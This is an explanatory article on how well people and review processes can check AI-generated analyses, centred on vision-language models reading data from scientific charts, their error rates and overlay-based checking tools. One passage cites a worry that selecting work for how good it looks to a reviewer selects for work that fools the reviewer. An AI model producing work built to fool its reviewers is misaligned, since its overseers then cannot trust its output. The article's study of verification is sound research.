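# Verifying AI-generated analyses: whether users can catch the errors, and which review processes do

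## What verifying an AI-generated analysis requires

An AI-generated analysis is quantitative work in which an AI model carries out some or all of the steps between the raw material and the written conclusion. The user usually gets back data that the model collected or extracted, code that processes the data, the statistics the code prints, and some paragraphs on what the statistics mean. An error at any stage can reach those paragraphs. A misread number shifts an average, and a bug can drop half the rows without warning. Many users read only the written conclusions, and lack the time or training to go through the rest.

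The appearance of an analysis doesn't help much in judging whether it is reliable. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise and months of labour, and that this effort worked as a rough filter against bad work. Models can now produce plausible-looking work with little effort, but someone still has to go through it to find out whether it is reliable.

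A researcher might want to pool the results of earlier experiments whose numbers exist only as bars and points in published charts. Recovering numbers from a chart is called figure extraction, or plot digitisation. She gives a model 100 figures, gets back 2,000 values, a script that analyses them and a summary of the result, and then has to decide whether to use any of it.

The model is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Software cuts the chart image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model processes these together with the words of the question, then writes its answer piece by piece, generating "0.10" the same way it generates any other text. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models this way on figures from biology preprints. Each model received one figure and one question and returned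 a single number, with no record of how it got it. The best model came within 5% of the right value on 87.5% of the questions. The study also tested a coding agent, which is a model that can run programs. It took about 26 turns per question, cropping and enlarging the chart and, in most runs, measuring pixel positions directly. Converting those positions to values takes the same arithmetic that digitising software uses. If the axis label 0 sits at pixel row 900 and the label 0.10 at row 400, a bar whose top is at row 410 has a height of 0.10 × (900 − 410) / (900 − 400) = 0.098.

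### Verification and the things people mistake for it

Verifying an output means comparing it with something that settles whether it is right. One question in the PlotGround test asks for the height of a bar in a chart of food consumption, the one at 500 parts per million of a compound called menadione. The reference value, which the test treats as correct, is 0.098525 grams and comes from the data behind the chart. If the tolerance (the largest error that still counts as correct) is ±5%, an answer of 0.10 passes because it is 1.5% off, and 0.09 fails because it is almost 9% off.

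The phrase "treats as correct" is a deliberate hedge. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that seemed to disagree with the data their own authors had deposited. In one, a bar stops at about 7.7 where the table implies 8.28. Two careful people could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same extracted number if one checked it against the figure and the other against the table.

A plausibility check tests only whether an output could be right. Food intake can't be negative, so a minus sign in that column is an error a reader can spot in a second. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar shortcuts in physics, where checking signs and conservation laws can sometimes rule out a wrong answer with very little work. It also gives a molecular biology example in which some candidate answers satisfy several easily checked conditions and fail only under a longer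 scan. The bar has the same problem, because 0.09 passes every plausibility check that 0.0985 passes.

Replication here means doing the work again and comparing the results. (Scientists also use the word for repeating an experiment with new subjects, which is much more work.) If a second reading of the figure differs from the first by more than the tolerance, the value needs to be rechecked. If the two agree, that is evidence that the value is right, but not proof, because both readers may have made the same mistake.

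Validation means checking whether the analysis answers the right question. The researcher's value of 0.0985 grams may be correct to the last digit and still be unusable, because her pooled estimate requires consumption per gram of body weight. She can't discover this mismatch by checking the value against the bar.

A reader can rarely check a written conclusion by looking up one number. Ma lists what the reader has to do instead: identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions the author never stated, check that the evidence supports the claim, and judge whether the methods suit the question. The last step is partly validation. Each new reader has to repeat this work, because most of what the first reader worked out is never written down.

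Reviewers, human or model, miss errors and raise false alarms, and two ratios measure these failings separately. Suppose that 100 values contain 10 errors, and that a reviewer flags 8 values, 6 of them correctly. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Flag precision is the share of the reported errors that are real, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. This review leaves four errors in the data and sends two correct values for an unnecessary second check. A reviewer can raise either ratio by letting the other fall. For example, flagging all 100 values gives a detection rate of 100% and a flag precision of 10%. (Medical papers call the two ratios sensitivity and positive predictive value; computer scientists call them recall and precision.) Only someone who already knows where all ten errors are can calculate the detection rate. The reviewer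 can't, because the four missed errors look the same to them as the correct values they didn't flag.

### The claim that checking is easier than producing

People who favour handing work to AI often grant that models make mistakes, but say this is tolerable because checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, gives a clear example. If two 1,000-digit primes are multiplied together, finding them from the product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. When checking is that much easier than finding the answer, an unreliable source of answers is good enough.

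Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he worked at OpenAI, gives the fullest defence of the principle that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. He was writing about AI safety research, but he stated the principle generally. Buyers compare smartphones they could never build, and employers judge an employee's work in a fraction of the time it took to do. His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate reviewing committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

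The ratio is more than eighty to one, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement about merit is also little evidence that either committee would have noticed a wrong number in a table. One of the exceptions Leike himself lists closely fits data analysis. He doubts that code is easier to evaluate than to write if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it.

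Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) describes how the difference in effort between doing a task and checking the result varies by task. A sudoku takes long to solve and moments to check. Some data-processing programs take as long to check as to write, because the checker has to follow someone else's code and make sure it works. Fact-checking every statement in an essay takes longer than writing it. An AI-generated analysis consists largely of data-processing code and an essay about the results, so checking it may take as much work as producing it, or more.

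Wei's more useful observation is that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Anybody can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key, and a programmer with good test cases can judge a solution without reading it line by line. Wei also argues that AI developers can most easily train models on tasks that are quick and objective to check. If he is right, errors should persist longest in the parts of an analysis that nobody can check quickly.

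The bluntest objection to the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one is John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He says the intuition comes from NP, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are, roughly, easy to verify, so the claim is circular. His counterexample is a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt.

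Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that a client can send back any program that does not obviously halt and ask for a plainer one. He added that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has shown where it is, even if it was hard to find. The reply was that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything.

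Specifying what the checker has to establish resolves much of this dispute. A checker can show that one value is wrong by looking at that value alone, but has to look at all 2,000 values to show that none is wrong. Christiano argued that a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough for delegation to work, and it may well be enough for deterring fraud. A pooled estimate needs more thorough checking, because every missed error stays in the average.

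### One bar, 2,000 bars and a choice of model

A user can oversee work she could not have done herself only if four conditions are all met. Recognising a right answer must be easier for her than producing one. She must have material to compare the answer with, and the skill to make the comparison. She must also check either every item or a representative sample.

All four conditions hold when checking the height of a single bar. The figure provides the material needed, and most people who can read an axis can see within seconds whether 0.10 is about right. With the table of plotted values open, they only have to look up one cell. Checking that one item also gives complete coverage. Even here, though, skill varies. In *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, four people digitised 43 published time-series graphs. They read the heights very accurately, but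 the number of graphs in which they seriously misplaced the time points ranged from 4 to 15 per person. The table is also often missing. Applying strict rules, Zhang and colleagues could rebuild the plotted values from deposited data for only 3,894 of 22,541 chart panels.

With 2,000 bars, each comparison is as simple as before, but checking them all is no longer quick. The most accurate model in the PlotGround test cost about one cent per value, so running it on the whole set would cost about $20. A person who spends thirty seconds on each value needs almost 17 hours. Going figure by figure should be quicker. One person digitising time-series graphs took 3 minutes 41 seconds per graph on average, so 100 such figures would take about six hours. But that person was extracting data, which is the job the researcher gave the model, so checking this way saves her no time over doing the work by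 hand. Glancing at each bar is quicker but misses any error too small to see.

Teams that prepare systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, have timed how long it takes to check data a machine extracted from whole papers, compared with extracting it by hand. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) found that a person needed 36 minutes per study, while the model needed 26.6 seconds and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing its output. Checking took about a third as long as extraction by hand and accounted for nearly all the time spent when the model was used. The saving was smaller with an older, pre-chatbot tool in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*. Extraction by hand took a median of 16.4 minutes, and reviewing and amending the machine's version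 took 13.8, compared with 8.0 for verifying a human colleague's extraction.

Newer comparisons disagree on how much time is saved. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, report a median saving of 41 minutes per study when a person verified a model's extraction, with accuracy of 91.0% against 89.0% for people working without the model. A small randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, measured 27.5 minutes with a model and 34.5 without, a difference that chance could explain. Checking is probably faster than extracting by hand, but by far less than eighty to one. These times do not measure how many errors reviewers caught.

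Checking is often easier than producing when a person does the producing, but it can cost far more than producing when a machine does. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it with an AI fact-checker cost more than 20 cents. *NOVA* (2026) derives formally that when verifying costs far more than generating, the capacity for checking determines the pace of discovery. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure will push people in that position to use the output unchecked. The researcher, who has spent $20 and faces six to seventeen hours of checking, probably feels that pressure.

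She could check 100 values drawn at random, which would take under an hour at thirty seconds each. This would give her a fair idea of how often the model errs, but on average she would find only one in twenty of the errors.

The claim can fail earlier, at the choice of statistical model. Suppose the script averages all 2,000 values and computes the standard error, a measure of the average's uncertainty, as though the values were independent. Values from one figure share a laboratory and a method, and often the same animals, so they tend to resemble each other. If each figure supplies twenty values and the correlation between values within a figure is 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5 times what it would be for independent values. The 2,000 values then carry about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the true standard error is more than three times the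 one the script prints.

The output shows no sign of this error. The code runs, its arithmetic is correct, and the confidence interval is narrow. The researcher can't look up the right model in a table. To see the fault, she has to know how clustered data affect a standard error, find out how the experiments were run, and weigh the alternatives, which is most of the work of choosing the model herself. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* also worries that selecting work because it looks good to a reviewer selects for work that fools the reviewer. This risk is greatest when the reviewer can judge the work only by how good it looks.

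Christiano and Leike (in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*) both argue that judging whether a reported flaw is real is much easier than finding it. That helps the researcher here. If a statistician or a second AI model tells her that values from the same figure are not independent, she can group them by figure, rerun the script and see the interval widen. But she still depends on somebody raising the objection, and a critic who raises none has not shown that the statistical model is sound.

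## Errors in data that models read from figures

The 2,000 values have to match the figures they came from before standard errors are worth considering. Some won't match, and the harm depends on how many are wrong and in what way.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose a bar chart shows a treated group at 22.0 and a control group at 20.0. If the model returns 21.5 for the treated group, the reading is imprecise, since the model found the right bar and axis and misjudged only the height.

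Misreading an axis or scale usually causes larger errors. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is 316. A model that treats the axis as linear reads that point as 550, which is 74% too high. If the model overlooks a small "×10³" at the end of an axis, every value it reads from that axis is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

A model can also read both bars correctly but put the values in the wrong rows, listing 20.0 for the treated group and 22.0 for the control. The treatment then appears to have lowered a measurement that it raised. This swap can happen whenever the reader has to match colours to a legend or follow two curves that cross. Error bars can be mixed up in a similar way, because they may show either the standard deviation or the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group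 size. With ten animals in a group, a standard deviation of 5 corresponds to a standard error of 1.58. A table that lists 1.58 as the standard deviation understates the spread by a factor of about three.

An omitted value is a mark in the figure that has no row in the model's table, as when the model returns 18 rows for 20 bars. If it tends to skip very short bars, the average of the remaining values is too high. An invented value is a row that matches no mark in the figure, such as a value for week 6 when the chart has markers only at weeks 4 and 8.

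### How often current models misread a real figure

The PlotGround test measures recent models' error rates on published figures. Zhang and colleagues started from 10,540 biology preprints that came with data tables. An AI agent matched figures to tables, rebuilt the plotted values where it could and wrote questions. People then checked the questions and kept 1,119, from 1,066 preprints. Each question identifies a value by labels visible in the figure, such as the mean head-twitch count at 1 mg/kg in panel b. The sixteen models ran at their default settings and received the whole figure, reduced to at most 1,600 pixels on its longer side.

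| Model | Within ±5% | Within ±2% | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.1% | 66.6% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.8% | 65.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.9% | 57.7% | 2.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% | 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 55.6% | 0.63 |
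| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% | 4.24 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 42.6% | 0.22 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% | 8.37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.11 |
| Inkling | 50.3% | 32.0% | 0.87 |
| MiniMax M3 | 50.3% | 33.8% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 28.6% | 17.0% | 0.26 |

If the best model did equally well on the researcher's 100 figures, about 250 of her 2,000 values would be off by more than 5%, and about 524 by more than 2%. Price is a poor predictor of accuracy. Kimi K3 cost eight times as much per question as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 25 points lower. GPT-5.6 Luna scored within four points of the top model at a ninth of its cost.

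The prompt allowed models to answer "null" instead of giving a number, but all 17,904 answers were numbers, including those of the model that was wrong on more than two thirds of the questions. A user therefore can't take a full column of values as a sign that the figures were readable.

A 5% tolerance also allows more serious errors on some charts than on others. Almost a quarter of the questions concern volcano plots, in which each dot is typically a gene. The horizontal position shows how much the gene's activity changed, and the vertical position shows the strength of the statistical evidence, as the negative base-10 logarithm of a p-value. One question asks for the vertical position of the gene Hk2, which is 46.86. An answer 5% too low passes, but it is off by 2.3, which makes the implied p-value about 220 times too large. Anyone who converts such readings back into p-values needs a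 much stricter tolerance.

### Ticks and logarithmic axes

Zhang and colleagues also manually reviewed a selection of wrong answers. They describe recurring patterns but do not count them, so readers cannot tell from this review what share of the errors each pattern explains.

In one pattern of error, the models generally recognised that an axis was logarithmic but misread points between the labelled ticks. For a point at 252.59, one model answered 300, which is 19% too high. If a factor of ten covers 100 pixels on that axis, the point lies 100 × log₁₀(2.5259) = 40.2 pixels above the tick labelled 100, and 300 lies 47.7 pixels above it. The model would then have misplaced the point by 7.5 pixels, which is hardly visible on a crowded figure. To stay within 5%, it would have to place the point to within about two pixels.

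The other pattern is answering with the value of a nearby tick mark. In one horizontal bar chart with labels at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, models were asked to read a bar with a value of 4.99, which visibly runs past the last gridline. Eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4, three answered 5, and some of the others were far off, with answers as high as 40. The paper's explanation is that models locate a mark relative to the nearest tick and then report that tick, or a round number close to it. If so, models will read values near a tick more accurately than values between ticks, whatever their average accuracy.

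Snapping can erase the differences an analysis is meant to measure, as when bars at 4.2 and 4.99 both become 4. Bars between ticks can snap up or down, so some of the errors cancel in an average, but a bar that runs past the last label can only snap down. Half the models gave the same wrong answer, so a second model's agreement would not have shown that the answer was right.

### The same values from tables

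Some of the difficulty disappears when the model can use the underlying data instead of reading the figure. Zhang and colleagues reworded 500 of the questions so that they no longer mentioned panels or bars, and gave them to the coding agent (Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5). The agent always had the text of the paper. It answered 90.0% of the questions to within 5% when it also had the figures, and 97.4% when it had the deposited tables instead. With both, it reached 98.2%, opening a table for 492 questions and a figure image for only 20.

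Figures and tables differed more in precision than in accuracy. Among the answers that passed, the median error was 0.39% from figures and 0.001% from tables. Tables also cost less, at 11 cents a question compared with 41 cents for figures, because the agent didn't have to crop and measure. If the cost per value stayed the same, 2,000 values would cost about $226 from tables and $816 from figures.

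With the tables, the agent still got 13 of 500 questions wrong. It had no bar heights to misjudge, so the more likely causes are a wrong row, a wrong calculation, or a question that fits more than one number in the paper.

The same model scored 74.4% when it had to answer from a single look at the figure. The agent's measuring tools may not account for the whole rise to 90.0%, because the agent also had the paper's text, a differently worded question and images at a different resolution. Still, cropping a panel and measuring its pixels is an obvious way to prevent snapping, and the low median error suggests that it often works.

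### Why ordinary figures may be harder

Every step in building PlotGround favoured figures that are easy to read. The agent that wrote the questions picked the clearest target in each panel, preferring large marks with space around them. It dropped a candidate if its reading of the figure differed from the value in the matched table by 15% or more. The rule was meant to catch figures matched to the wrong table, but it also removes figures that a model can't read. Human checkers then excluded figures in which they couldn't read the target reliably. A researcher pooling old experiments can't choose her figures this way, so her error rates may well be higher than those in the table above. The benchmark's ten chart types also don't include heatmaps. *Revolutionizing Scientific Figure Decoding* (2025) tested language models on heatmaps, contour plots and 3D plots from materials science, but describes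 its results as preliminary.

Her task also differs from PlotGround's, where each question specifies which mark to read. She would give the model a figure with twenty bars and ask for all their values, so the model would have to find the bars, count them and attach the right label to each. Testing one value at a time can't show how often a model leaves out a bar or adds one.

### Whole tables, and a score that ignores the labels

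Carstensen (2026), in *PlotPick*, tested models on converting whole charts into tables. PlotPick is an open-source tool that sends figures from papers to a vision-language model. The benchmark compares such models with DePlot, a 2023 model trained only for this task, on synthetic charts that software drew from known numbers.

On 300 charts from the ChartX collection, nine vision-language models scored between 79.1% and 96.0%, and DePlot scored 74.3%. On 529 charts from the PlotQA collection, six of the nine scored between 56.7% and 89.2%, and DePlot scored 87.0%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on both. These are the corrected results; in the first version, most of the PlotQA replies were scored against the wrong axis. All nine models are older than the strongest models in PlotGround, and several are small, cheap versions, so the results are weak evidence of the best that models can do now.

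The percentages measure numeric F1, which combines two questions: how many of the true numbers appear in the reply, and how many of the reply's numbers are true. It works out as

F1 = 2 × matches / (numbers in the reply + numbers in the true table),

where a match is a number within 5% of a true one. If the true table has 10 numbers and the reply has 9, of which 8 match, the score is 16/19, or 84%. Omitted values lower the score because there are fewer matches. Invented values lower it because they enlarge the reply.

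But the formula contains only numbers, not the group each belongs to. If the true table gives 22.0 for treatment and 20.0 for control, and the reply swaps them, both numbers still match and the score is 100%. The scoring on PlotQA is even more lenient. Its reference data cover only one series per chart, so the score is that of the best-fitting row or column in the reply, even if the reply labels it as a different series. Carstensen acknowledges this and points out that such mislabeling may be the most important error for a meta-analysis, which depends on knowing which value belongs to which arm of a trial. The 96.0% therefore means only that the right numbers were nearly always somewhere in the table.

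The evidence on omissions is more direct, though it concerns DePlot. A box plot shows the median, quartiles and extremes of each group, but DePlot returned only one number per box. It returned an average of 5.2 numbers for charts whose true tables held 26.9, and scored 24.8% on them. On PlotQA, 71 of DePlot's 529 tables were missing one row, a mistake the two strongest vision-language models never made there.

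The results also suggest that accuracy depends on which charts are tested. The 300 ChartX charts cover six common types, such as bar charts, line charts and histograms. On a separate set of charts that Carstensen used during development, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 93.9% on those six types and 71.8% on the other twelve types in the collection. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 91.2% to 67.4%. Both drops are larger than the gap between the best and worst of the nine models on the six common types. Two of those six types are also easier because they print each value beside its mark, so a model can read the value without measuring.

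### What a 5% error does to a difference

An error of 5% sounds tolerable, and for a single bar it often is. Meta-analyses, however, usually pool differences. A common measure is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which lets a reviewer combine studies that used different scales. Carstensen gives an example with means of 20.0 and 22.0 and a standard deviation of 5. The true standardised difference is

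(22.0 − 20.0) / 5 = 0.40.

If the model reads the first mean 5% too high and the second 5% too low, it returns 21.0 and 20.9, and the difference becomes −0.1 / 5 = −0.02. If the errors are reversed, it returns 19.0 and 23.1, and the difference becomes 4.1 / 5 = 0.82. All four readings would count as correct at the usual tolerance. The researcher records either no effect or a conventionally large one, depending on which pair she gets.

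The range is wide because subtracting one mean from the other removes the 20 units they share but keeps the errors in both. Those errors can total as much as 2.1 (5% of 20 plus 5% of 22), while the difference between the means is only 2.0. A tolerance of 2% narrows the range to between 0.23 and 0.57. If both readings were off by 0.39%, the median error of the coding agent's accepted answers, the result would lie between 0.37 and 0.43.

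Those are worst cases. If the errors in the two readings are independent, and each reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within its 5% band, the typical error in the standardised difference is about 0.17. That is still large for one study, but such errors mostly cancel over many studies. Errors that both means share have little effect even in one study. For example, if the model reads both means 5% too high, the result is 0.42.

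Averaging across more studies does not remove errors that favour one group. If the treatment raises the outcome, for example, treated bars may extend past the last axis label more often than control bars do. A model that reads those bars as ending at the label will then repeatedly underestimate the effect. Swapping the two groups is worse, because it turns an effect of 0.40 into −0.40 even though every number in the table is correct.

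### Materials science and clinical trials

Tests in other fields partly measure the errors that PlotGround's design excludes. In *Beyond Text and Tables*, Roy, Grisan and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models to collect values for a property of piezoelectric ceramics, materials that produce a charge under pressure, from 50 published articles. The output had to pair each value with its material's composition, so a correct number attached to the wrong material counted as an error. With Gemini 3 Flash, 96% of the extracted pairs were correct, and the system recovered 95% of the pairs in the articles. With GPT-5.1, these shares were 71% and 63%. The Gemini result is encouraging because it comes from real figures and covers labels. However, the system also had access to the articles' text, which may have helped it identify some labels that were unclear from the figure alone.

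*Graph-FINDER* (Cha, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a language model, which reads the axis limits, units and legend, and ordinary image-processing code, which then traces each coloured curve and converts its position into numbers. Measured against 87 line graphs that people had digitised by hand, the average error was 1.8% of the vertical axis range. On an axis from 0 to 100, an error of that size is only 2% of a value of 90 but 18% of a value of 10.

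Reading the labels caused more trouble than tracing the curves. The system recognised legends correctly 92.4% of the time and axis units 95.8% of the time. Known causes of failure included logarithmic axes, charts with two vertical axes and overlapping grey curves. LineEX, an older tool that Cha and colleagues ran for comparison, sometimes assigned part of one curve to a neighbouring curve where the two met. One of their measures of success, a rank correlation averaging above 0.92, has a weakness much like that of numeric F1. It compares only the order of the points, so a curve read with the wrong axis limits can still score a perfect 1.

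The most detailed recent numbers for clinical figures come from a system that combines text recognition with fixed rules for finding axes and bars, rather than from a vision-language model. In *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data from bar chart raster images*, Cardaras, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 28 bar charts from trials of treatments for an eye disease. It found only 292 of the 369 bars in the 26 charts it recognised. Of the bars it found, 81.2% came out within 5% of values that two people had measured, and 63.0% within 2%. Counting the missed bars as failures, it recovered 64% of the bars to within 5%. The system tended to miss bars on charts with dense gridlines, and most of its largest errors arose when the text recognition confused the digits 2 and 7.

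A vision-language model may not fail in the same places. But for any tool, an accuracy figure based only on the values the tool returned doesn't account for the values it missed.

### How accurately people digitise figures

People make these errors too, and they did all of this work for most of the history of meta-analysis. With digitising software, a person marks the two ends of each axis, types in their values and clicks on the points, and the software converts the clicks into data values. *Extracting data from figures using software* (Puljak, 2016) describes a comparison that Puljak and her colleagues made using figures from randomised trials, whose authors supplied the original numbers. Two people read the figures by eye and again with a program called Plot Digitizer. Their readings matched the original data 66% and 69% of the time by eye, and 75% and 73% of the time when they used the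 software. The software cut the time by 47%. The two readers agreed with each other only about half the time by either method.

Those percentages depend on how close two numbers must be to count as agreeing, so comparing 75% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.5% doesn't show that the model is better. Manual digitising looks better in other tests. In one evaluation of WebPlotDigitizer, a widely used free tool, two coders extracted 3,596 points from 36 graphs of the kind psychologists use to track one person over time. Their agreement with each other and their accuracy were both high. *Crack width and crack spacing in reinforced and prestressed concrete elements* compares readings from 24 engineering graphs with published tables. The readings averaged 99.4% of the true crack widths and 100.1% of the true steel stresses, with a scatter of 2.6% and 0.7% respectively.

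PlotGround provides, as a by-product, the closest thing to a direct comparison between people and models. Zhang and colleagues had people remeasure the 1,205 draft questions with WebPlotDigitizer, and the readings came within 2% of the proposed answer on 1,074 of them (89%). The best model came that close on 73.8% of the questions that were kept. The two sets of questions aren't identical, and some of the discarded drafts had wrong answers, which lowers the people's score. A careful person with digitising software therefore still seems to be more precise than a model answering from one look. But automated software can be more accurate than people on a narrow task. In *SurvdigitizeR*, an automated method had an average error of 0.012 on 60 simulated survival curves, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for manual digitising.

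Human errors can also be biased in one direction. In *A Global Oceanic Dataset of Dissolved Organophosphate Esters*, WebPlotDigitizer readings were 94% to 100% of the reported values for concentrations above 100 nanograms per litre, and 100% to 120% for concentrations below that. A true concentration of 75 could therefore be recorded as 90. An error of a pixel or two is a larger share of a small value, but that doesn't explain why the errors below 100 were all overestimates.

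Error bars, like differences, are harder to read accurately than means because the same misreading is a larger share of a smaller quantity. In a demonstration on a pain trial, Puljak reads a mean of 6.54 with the ends of its error bar at 6.99 and 6.00, which makes the bar 0.45 long on one side and 0.54 on the other. If the bar was symmetric, as such bars usually are, the 0.09 discrepancy is a reading error. It is little more than 1% of the mean but 20% of the shorter length, and the bar's length determines the study's weight in a meta-analysis.

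Some developers still prefer to have people read data from figures. *MacAma* describes a system in which AI agents screen the literature and extract data from text, while researchers read the figures with graphing software because those numbers are used directly to calculate effect sizes. Figures can supply much of a meta-analysis's data. In *Efficacy of Epimedii Folium and related preparations in experimental osteoporosis*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, 116 of the 374 comparisons came from graphs that the reviewers had digitised by hand. They rechecked the most extreme results against the figures, but no two people had read the graphs separately, so they couldn't calculate agreement between readers.

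## Checking extracted values against the figure and its data

Extracted numbers are hard to check on their own. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had each extracted chart data more than ten times. The interviewees could easily see when a model had left values out, but they couldn't tell whether the values it returned were right. One trusted digitising software because it displays every marked point on the chart. Most useful checks also link numbers back to their source, though each misses some kinds of error.

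### Drawing the values back onto the figure

The most direct check is to redraw the chart from the extracted values, with the same axes and layout, and lay it over the original. Correct values produce marks that cover the original ones. A misread bar ends too high or too low, an omitted value leaves an original mark uncovered, and an invented value adds a mark where the original has none.

*ChartRevive* (Ueno and Pandey, 2026) describes a tool built around this check. A model extracts the data, the user lines up the axes, and the program draws each value as a coloured marker on the original image. The user can drag a misplaced marker to the right position, which updates the number in the table. The user can also fade between the original and the redrawn chart, or overlay them with the original in green, the redrawn chart in red and the overlap in grey. Ueno and Pandey have not yet run a formal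 user study, so nobody knows how much time the tool saves or how many errors its users catch.

An overlay shows how far a mark has moved on the page, not the percentage error in its value. Suppose an axis from 0 to 40 is 400 pixels long, so each unit takes up ten pixels. A 5% error in a bar of 22 moves its top by 11 pixels, which most people would notice, but the same percentage error in a bar of 2 moves the top by only one pixel.

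The axes of the new chart have to come from the original figure, not from the model. If the model overlooked a "×10³" and the script scales the new axis to the model's numbers, the bars will match the original even though every value is wrong by a factor of 1,000. ChartRevive has a related weakness. When an extracted value lies outside the axis range that the model reported, the program widens the axis to fit it. A warning would serve the user better, because such a value means that the model misread either the value or the axis.

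### Letting a model compare the two charts

*Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots* (Polak and Morgan, 2025) describes PlotExtract, an automatic procedure that includes re-plotting. The model first reads the plot and returns its data, or returns nothing if it finds the plot unreadable. It then writes Python code to redraw the plot from those data. Software runs the code and sends any error message back to the model for correction. In a new conversation, the model then receives both images and answers yes or no to whether they show the same, or almost the same, data. If the answer is no, the procedure sets the plot aside for a person to review.

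Polak and Morgan tested PlotExtract on 50 randomly chosen published plots, 44 of which they could digitise by hand. It accepted 36 of those 44 and none of the other six. Its recall, the share of real points it found, was 91.3%. Its precision, the share of extracted points that corresponded to real ones, was 92.7% in the paper's text but 91.7% in its results table. The points were off by an average of 2.6% of the data's vertical range and 2.7% of its horizontal range. The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

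Precision and recall are more lenient here than they sound. The scoring paired each extracted point with the nearest real one and, with rare exceptions, continued until every point in the shorter list had a match, even if the last points paired were far apart. If a plot has ten points and the model returns ten, all ten normally count as found, even if one is badly misplaced. Precision and recall therefore mostly measure whether the model returned the right number of points, while the average errors measure how accurately it placed them.

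Polak and Morgan report no results without the final comparison, so the number of bad extractions it stops is unknown. They say that when PlotExtract wrongly rejected a usable plot, the comparison was almost always responsible and the extracted data were probably correct. These false alarms take up some human time.

A model that has to judge whether two whole plots are "almost the same" probably misses small errors. Polak and Morgan found that the model extracting the values tends to continue patterns, so it returns 4 for the point at 4.1 in the series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 5, 6. On a 400-pixel axis from 0 to 6, that moves the point by about seven pixels. A person could see that shift in an overlay, but a model comparing the whole plots would probably still call them almost the same.

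### A perfect overlay of a wrong table

Suppose a chart shows an outcome at weeks 4 and 8, with orange bars for treated animals and blue bars for controls. The model measures all four bars perfectly but swaps the two legend entries.

| Bar | Height | Group in the printed legend | Group in the model's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4, orange | 22.0 | Treated | Control |
| Week 4, blue | 20.0 | Control | Treated |
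| Week 8, orange | 26.0 | Treated | Control |
| Week 8, blue | 21.0 | Control | Treated |

A script now redraws the chart using the model's own record of the colours, in which blue means treated. It draws the "treated" value of 20.0 as a blue bar, and the original has a blue bar of the same height in the same place. All four bars match to the pixel, but the table shows the treatment lowering the outcome by 2 at week 4 and by 5 at week 8, when the treatment actually raised it by those amounts. The two charts differ only in the wording of their legends, which is easy to overlook when comparing bars.

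The person checking can see the swap by taking the colours from the printed legend instead. The script then draws the treated values in orange, and at week 8 the orange bar stops at 21, while the original reaches 26. An overlay can't test anything that the new chart copies from the model, such as the scale of an axis or the meaning of a colour.

### Measuring a value again

Digitising software gives a second reading that doesn't depend on the model, but the user first has to calibrate the axes by marking points with known values. According to *Digitize Charts*, the WebPlotDigitizer manual, the user marks two such points on each axis and chooses a linear, logarithmic or date scale. A bar chart needs only two points, both on the axis that measures the bars.

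The manual advises choosing calibration points as far apart as possible, because a misplaced click then distorts the extracted values less. Suppose an axis from 0 to 100 is 500 pixels long, and the user clicks one pixel too high on the upper calibration point. If that point is the tick at 100, a bar that reaches 100 is read as 99.8. If it is the tick at 10, only 50 pixels above zero, the same bar is read as 98, and every other value on the axis is also about 2% too low.

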